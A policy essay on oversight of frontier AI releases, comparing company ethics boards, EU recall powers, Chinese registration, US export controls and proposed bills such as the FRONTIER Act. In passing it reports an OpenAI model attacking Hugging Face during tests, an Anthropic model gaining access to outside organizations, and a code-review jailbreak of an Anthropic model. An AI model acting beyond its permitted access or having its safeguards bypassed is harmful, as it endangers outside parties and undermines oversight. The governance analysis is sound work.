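Several of the board's members think AI companies should learn from it. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title refers to the story of Ulysses, which people had also used to describe Anthropic's promise to pause. Her earlier essay, *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, examined the long document in which Anthropic sets out how its model should behave. She found the document "heartening, earnest and deeply alarming",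 and more concerned with the model's character than with anybody's rights. Yoshino and Lemos summarize her complaint as being that it has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognize users' rights.

A board like Meta's could deal with part of that complaint. Users could appeal when a model refused a legitimate request or mishandled their information, and the board could make binding rulings on what the company had to do. It could also publish its reasons, as Meta's board does in every full decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee keeps its decisions private. An essay in Just Security criticizes that secrecy and notes that having the committee did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution. Without published decisions, outsiders don't know whether the committee considered the matter.

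The Oversight Board's after-the-fact review is a poor fit for release decisions. The Board usually takes weeks or months to review a post that is already online, and Meta can then reverse its original decision. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo the harm the model has already done. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people have copies that nobody can recall. To stop a dangerous model, a board has to see it before release, and the developer has to wait for the board's decision.

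### Boards that could only advise

In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Schuett found only limited research on how to set one up in practice. Companies have mostly learned by trying, and some of the best-known attempts ended quickly or badly.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had one of the more serious advisory boards. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. The technology was unreliable at the time, so the company gave up little by waiting.

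In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers for police use. The members voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. This went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days of announcing it.

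The resignations achieved more than the vote had. They showed the public that the company's own advisers opposed the plan, while reporters and parents were asking about it. But the public reaction to armed drones in schools was already fierce, so Axon might have paused anyway. The company had promised only a pause, and the members who resigned could no longer object from inside if Axon resumed the plan. Advisers can carry out a threat to resign only once, and it works best when the public is already paying attention, which is unlikely for a technical dispute over a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

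Google dissolved its external advisory council on AI about a week after announcing it, before the council had given any advice. Google had named eight members in March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. One member soon declined to serve, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. The employees stopped the council even though they had no formal role in choosing it. As at OpenAI in 2023, the staff had more power than the people with official positions.

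When Google bought DeepMind, the British AI laboratory, in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never made public. DeepMind's leaders wanted something much stronger than an advisory council. They then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

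The people who asked for a veto at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI could still hold up something the other side wanted. Ben & Jerry's got its independent board in 2000 because Unilever wanted to complete its purchase of the company. OpenAI accepted the attorneys general's terms in 2025 because it wanted them not to oppose its restructuring. DeepMind's leaders asked for independence after they had sold the company to Google, which paid for its researchers and computers and lost nothing by refusing.

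## Which governments can already block or withdraw a model?

The European Union, China and the United States can all keep a model away from the public, though only China generally expects companies to register a service before launching it. The European Commission gained the power to take models off the market in August 2026 but has not used it. The US government has no general power to approve releases, but in June 2026 one of its orders led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models.

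### The European Union's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask a provider to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products people already have.

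The Commission can ask for steps to reduce a risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The article requires only that a withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". This wording gives the Commission considerable discretion, although a court would probably want strong evidence for such a drastic step.

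A provider that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue from one model in the EU and ignored a request to withdraw that model there, the model's EU revenue would cover the maximum fine in about 55 days. A fine alone might therefore not make a determined developer comply.

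The Act doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, so a dangerous one could reach users before the Commission has looked at it. The duties on general-purpose models began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11 a Commission spokesman, answering a question about OpenAI's agents, warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

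By late November the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, was still asking about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that had gained access to three outside organizations. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions about how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their practices. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the Commission to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

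The law may partly explain the slow start. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Both happened during testing, whereas a withdrawal applies to a model that is on the market.

The Commission also has few people for the job. McNeil (2026) reported that its new enforcement team had 38 members, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. According to the open letter, the Act's most demanding rules also depend on what companies declare about themselves. The law firm Sorainen notes that the Commission can check some of this under rules it adopted in July 2026 for evaluating models directly.

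European regulators have acted faster under older laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. But the order was about privacy, and OpenAI could satisfy the regulator without changing its model's capabilities.

### Registration in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilize people. Regulators apply this requirement broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

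The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, in practice expects generative AI services to register before they open, although the written rules give a company ten working days after opening to file its algorithm. The rules then give the regulator 30 working days to process a complete filing. The company tests its own model and submits the results, and officials can test it too. If a service breaks the rules, the regulator can order the company to correct it or suspend it.

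The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and the number has grown since. It names the services it accepts but apparently not those it rejects, so outsiders can't tell how often it refuses.

This is the closest thing to a standing veto over releases in any of the three jurisdictions, but it mainly regulates what a model tells the public. The measures require content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban incitement against the state, discrimination and false information. A model could meet these requirements and still be good at cyberattacks. The measures also exempt research and internal use, as long as the company does not offer the service to the public in mainland China.

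### Voluntary testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models before release, under agreements with their developers. It made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

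The center has more access to models than most outside bodies do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see a model's full abilities, and the center can test in classified settings. But the agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", and NIST mentions no power to delay or forbid a release, so a developer could apparently release a model even if the center found a serious danger.

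President Trump extended this approach in an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

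An earlier draft proposed 90 days. PPC Land reports that Trump put off signing it after industry objections, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Some lawyers think developers will still find it hard to refuse. An analysis on Mondaq cites the damage to a company's reputation if it declines and the risk of scrutiny on national security grounds. Anthropic came under such scrutiny ten days after Trump signed the order, even though it had worked with the government on testing.

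### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It therefore also restricted some internal use. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

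CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

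The controls thus in effect withdrew models already on the market, and then limited their return. On June 26 the government let some US companies use Mythos again, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026) in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that the government chose these companies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, once it had reviewed the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

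Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether there had been a danger. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had seen this technique find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The government had given it only verbal evidence. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, according to Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

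Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published enough evidence for outsiders to check its case. The quick reversal could mean either that the concern was exaggerated or that it was real and Anthropic fixed it. But the episode did show that a government can act within hours if it already has a law it can use, even one that wasn't written for AI safety.

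### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord was voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

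The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an external auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

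By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It should also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

None of these steps gives anyone new power to stop a release. An auditor can report that a company's controls don't work, and the board committee can read the report, but the accord lets the company decide what to do next. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that no way of enforcing the accord had been announced. Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but did not say they would have any authority over releases.

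Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees concerned with safety. Outside auditors could still give such a committee a second source of information. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

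Breaking a moral commitment carries no legal penalty, so *L* in the earlier inequality would be close to zero. That probably understates the pressure on the companies. They had just watched the government cut off a competitor's best models, and they may expect the administration to retaliate in other ways if they embarrass it.

### When Anthropic tried to limit the government

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. The designation threatens a company's defense business but does not stop it from releasing models to the public.

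Anthropic challenged the decision in court. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

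The majority's reasoning could conflict with AI safety. A developer that can change or switch off a model after delivery has a way to stop it from doing harm, but a military customer may see that ability as a threat.

### Who decides, and who can appeal?

| Power | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides | Who can appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU withdrawal or recall | The step is "necessary and appropriate" | None in Article 93 | European Commission | The provider, in the EU courts |
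| Chinese registration | A public service that could shape opinion | Before opening, in practice | Cyberspace Administration of China | The company, under general administrative law |
| US testing before release | The developer volunteers | Up to 30 days' access under the June order | The developer | No decision to appeal |
| US export controls | A national security concern | At once, in Anthropic's case | Commerce Department | The company, on narrow grounds |
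| White House accord | The company has signed | December 31 and January 31 | Each company | No decision to appeal |

The EU gives developers the clearest protection. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a passage of the Act that gives model providers the procedural rights in EU product law. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, unless the matter is urgent. The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

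An American company has fewer rights to challenge export controls. If the Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as seems likely, the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies did not apply. In court, Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the order was unconstitutional or beyond the department's authority. It complied and negotiated instead, which got its models back sooner than most lawsuits would have.

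These rights mostly protect companies that want to keep a model available. Someone who thinks a government has wrongly left a dangerous model on the market has far fewer options. The EU goes furthest. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider, and a scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, but both powers are only advisory.

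### Does the state share its veto with anyone?

China's registration requirement is a shared veto in the sense that a developer needs someone else's agreement before opening a service. The European and American powers apply mainly after a release, and in each case the government decides alone. The EU's structured dialogue comes closest to joint decision-making, but the Commission chooses whether to hold one and whether to accept what the provider offers.

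This makes a government's power harder to get round than a company's own arrangements. Microsoft and OpenAI could agree to drop their expert panel on AGI, and Unilever's successor could rewrite the bylaws at Ben & Jerry's, but Anthropic could not drop the Commerce Department's oversight or rewrite its rules. Still, the power depends on the government's willingness to use it, which may be weaker because governments also want things from AI companies.

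The United States wants to stay ahead of China, buy AI for its military and keep investment flowing. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the day's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The cut from 90 days to 30 in the June order suggests that industry can weaken even a voluntary review.

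Governments can also use a power too readily, or against the wrong company. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models but left GPT-5.5 available, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. The government may have had a good reason that it did not disclose. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon dispute influenced the export controls, but the California ruling makes it reasonable to ask whether it did. If developers come to believe that the administration uses safety orders to punish companies it dislikes, they will be slower to share bad news with government testers.

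The threat of such orders may also give the government influence it has no formal right to. Ruwitch and Simon reported that in late June, while the controls on Anthropic were still partly in force, OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model. This gave the government a say over the release, with no published standard or obvious way to appeal.

The EU has different interests. The companies it has questioned are American, so a withdrawal would do European developers little harm and might even help them. The signers of the open letter argued that enforcement would benefit European companies, which may be true but will not reassure American ones. But the Commission also has reasons to hold back, because European businesses use these models and the EU wants American support for a global agreement on AI. China's measures give equal weight to development and security,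 and a regulator that registers hundreds of services is clearly not trying to stop the industry.

In its June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The United States has no such process. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball says Congress is at an impasse.

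## What powers would the proposed independent safety boards have?

Most of the independent bodies that lawmakers and AI companies proposed in 2026 would examine models and report on them, but could not block a release. The plans that include the power to block a release give it to the government. Congress had passed none of the bills by early December.

Several of the plans copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokerage firms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in a July 2026 essay, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to set one up. FINRA can put a firm out of business, but only because federal law backs it.

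### How the financial industry's regulator gets its power

FINRA is a nonprofit that lives mainly on fees and fines from the firms it regulates. Its power over them builds up in steps:

1. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join.
2. FINRA writes rules for its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, has to approve most of them after inviting public comment.
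3. FINRA inspects its members and can demand records and testimony. People who refuse can lose the right to work in the industry.
4. If a firm breaks the rules, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it.
5. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.

Expulsion from FINRA is a serious threat because membership is compulsory. An expelled firm cannot carry on as a nonmember, so *L* in the earlier inequality becomes roughly the value of the whole business. If FINRA could only impose fines, a rich firm could pay them and continue.

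The SEC also supervises FINRA, and can change its rules and remove its directors for misconduct. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through a fast-track process before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private regulator may therefore need oversight by a public agency for its harshest penalties to be lawful.

Supporters of a federally supervised version for AI, writing in Lawfare, see AI risk as a collective action problem. A developer might accept a costly precaution if it knew its rivals had to take it too, and compulsory membership would provide that assurance.

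### The companies' own standards body

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea (AFP, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers remain unclear (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

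The plan keeps FINRA's industry funding and its role in writing rules, but it has no public supervisor like the SEC, and no law would compel developers to join. The companies have not announced any fines or a power to expel members. Even an expelled company could still release models. It would lose a mark of approval, which would hurt only if governments or large customers required one. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and thinks the AI body is unlikely to get an equivalent supervisor.

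Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal oversight at first. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, a draft executive order stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

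On this view, the private authority is a first stage, and a later law could adopt its standards. The EU's AI Act offers some precedent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that the Act copied the system of rules, executive review and monitoring that AI companies had already built.

Still, the founders would have considerable influence over what a later law adopted. They would fund the authority and choose its first leaders, and the authority would decide which models count as "frontier" models. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, according to 李, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry also fear that the authority will keep out competitors, especially developers of open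 models who had little say in its design.

Antitrust law makes this harder because companies can break it by jointly agreeing to hold back products. Austin notes that AI developers have called this the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. The White House accord approves regular meetings on safety standards, but the morning after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, revealed that it was investigating several signatories over possible harm to consumers. FINRA has some protection from antitrust suits because the SEC supervises it. Without a similar supervisor, the AI authority might avoid any standard strict enough to keep a competitor's model off the market.

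The people under discussion to lead the authority also show how few experts there are. Two possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, the OpenAI committee member and former Anthropic trustee. The organizers had not yet approached everyone on their list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject very well, but if the same few people sit on every board, a mistake that one board makes is more likely to get past the others.

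Elon Musk has suggested that rival developers, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. This would bring in many more experts, though rivals have commercial reasons to find fault or look for secrets. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants companies to be required to fix the problems testers find, among other measures.

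### Senator Warner's bills

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at the government's standards agency. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts the bill with Trump's June order, under which developers give early access voluntarily.

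A developer that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. As PolicyRisk describes it, this fine punishes a developer for withholding a model, so a developer that handed the model over, learned that the NSA had found something alarming, and released it anyway would not owe it. The minimum is also tiny for the largest companies. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it took in $100,000 in less than a minute.

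In September Warner tried to pass another bill, which would create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it. A single objection was apparently enough because Warner had sought unanimous consent, so the defeat doesn't show how a majority would have voted. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

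Developers may object that 45 days is a long time in a fast-moving market. The delay would be much shorter if the board tested a model while the developer finished its own checks. Delay would matter more for an urgent fix to a model already in use, so such fixes would need a quicker route.

A more serious weakness is that both of Warner's deadlines are counted back from a release, so they might not cover tests like those behind the Hugging Face attack.

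### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give outsiders year-round access. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and OpenAI supports it. Its strictest rules cover developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

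The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out how a model could be stopped:

- The verifier continually assesses the developer's safeguards and can see unredacted records at any time.
- If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
- The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing a final order takes a fresh finding of danger.
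- The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington, D.C.

The verifier can therefore only advise, though it has far better access than most advisers. The Secretary holds the veto, which covers internal use as well as release. The summary describes a way for developers to challenge an order, but no way for anyone to challenge a refusal to issue one.

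OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of the bill. A verifier who saw the same evidence as OpenAI's staff on June 27 and judged the risk catastrophic would have had to alert the Secretary by June 30, a week before OpenAI resumed the tests. But the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a verifier might easily have agreed with the staff that the tests could continue.

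More likely, the bill would have led to a report to the government. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that a developer must report losing control of a model even if nobody is harmed, but the government can act only on much larger dangers.

A developer that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. That is about 5.5 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, and a successful new model could easily earn more. But willful defiance would also be a crime, and executives who might let the company pay a fine are much less likely to risk prosecution themselves.

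Like the FINRA system, the bill includes compulsory participation for the largest developers, fines and a public supervisor. Instead of expulsion, it provides for a temporary order against one model. Officials may be more willing to use this order because it is milder than closing a company.

### Who pays the verifier?

Each developer would hire its own verifier and presumably pay it. Companies hire and pay their financial auditors the same way, which has caused trouble. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt.

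The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require verifiers to disclose their sources of funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a strong reason to raise problems with developers. Congress's auditors would also report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

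These rules might not be enough. Probably only a handful of developers meet both financial thresholds, so a verifier that upset one of them could lose much of its income. Verifiers would be under much less pressure to please developers if the Under Secretary assigned them.

Some in the industry think the auditing goes too far. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

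The bill could also miss some dangerous models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Under Secretary may raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall below the threshold. Warner's July bill avoids this problem by covering models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so (U.S. Senate, 2026).

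### What would happen to California's law?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on frontier developers. Its sponsors are targeting laws such as California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days.

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims, but no power to block a release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, recommends that California strengthen outside assessment, make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. The guide also treats the law as a valuable experiment. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and what all three states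 learn could inform a federal law.

Replacing these laws with the FRONTIER Act would be a net gain for safety if the Commerce Department used its new powers. Otherwise, the states would have given up the chance to go further and gained little in return.

The guide's staffing shows how scarce expertise is. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, another has joined a California state agency, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. Public bodies can attract such people, but they compete with companies that usually pay far more.

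### Should the president control the regulator?

Gadinis thinks any federal AI regulator would come under political control. He writes that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office with that power. The Treasury prefers an AI version of FINRA that reports to a Treasury official. Gadinis objects to both proposals because the president could fire the official at the top, which means that even a strong law could leave the decision to one person.

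One proposal would have an independent board write safety standards and outside auditors check whether each company meets them. It is modeled on international accounting. Accountants' professional bodies began setting standards together in 1973 and controlled the process themselves for a quarter of a century. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognize the standards unless that arrangement changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began to be paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

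This design would protect an AI board's membership better than OpenAI's agreement with California does. A president could still influence the SEC's position, but the SEC is only one of several authorities in the group.

But accounting standards became binding because governments required companies to follow them. Without a similar law, a developer that failed an audit could release its model anyway. The accountants also took 28 years to become independent of their industry. AI developers could move faster by starting from the safety frameworks they already publish. The SEC's refusal suggests how governments might speed them up, for example by declining to buy models from companies that have not passed an audit.

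Gadinis's argument also applies less to some government plans than to others. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to make a written finding before issuing a final order, and to defend any order the developer challenges. The Act would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It might have given Anthropic a better chance to respond to the June export controls, although Commerce could perhaps have relied on other national security grounds. But these safeguards do little about an official who refuses to act because the president doesn't want to slow the industry.

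Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give the courts the final decision. Under its blueprint, the government would direct examinations of developers and, if other safeguards failed, ask a court to block or halt a model's development, internal use or release. A judge is harder for a president to pressure than an agency head, but the president's appointees would still decide whether to bring the case.

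### Amodei's plans

Dario Amodei's proposals became stricter over the second half of 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could do the testing itself or authorize private organizations to do it, and could then block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted the government's power to cover only those four dangers, with protections against political favoritism.

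By September, Amodei had concluded that testing was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up. It also proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed extending the government's veto to risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would cover some of the internal use that release vetoes miss. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was waiting, but evaluators with employee-like access could check.

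The plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called it "regulatory capture", meaning the industry would come to control its regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already questioned whether AI companies should police themselves, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

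That is a good reason to have someone else write the details, but a weaker argument against the plan itself. A mandatory wait would hurt the leading company more than most, because it gives rivals time to catch up. The charge of capture applies better to expensive testing requirements, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest developers.

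| Plan | Who picks the examiners | When they see a model | Power over a release | Who has the last word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The founding companies choose its leaders | Before release | None announced | Each company |
| Warner's July bill | The government | 21 days before release | Fines for withholding the model | The developer, once it has given access |
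| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed organizations | At any time | Commerce Secretary can suspend it | Federal courts |
| Gadinis's standards and audits | Independent of the industry | During an audit | None without a further law | Each company, unless a law requires compliance |
| ARI's blueprint | The government | During examinations it directs | Government can ask for a halt | A court |
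| Amodei's plans | The government, or testers it authorizes | Before release and during development | Government can block it | The government, within limits |

### Rivals abroad and the public at home

An American board could do little about a model that a foreign company trains and publishes for anyone to download. The FRONTIER Act covers foreign developers that do business in the United States, but a US order could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Supporters of American rules hope that other countries will adopt similar ones. Stan reported that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on September 22. OpenAI has asked the US government to lead work on global standards for AI that improves itself. Meanwhile, a board that delays American models for months might help a less careful competitor. A delay of a few weeks is easier to defend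 if the leading American models are well ahead of their competitors.

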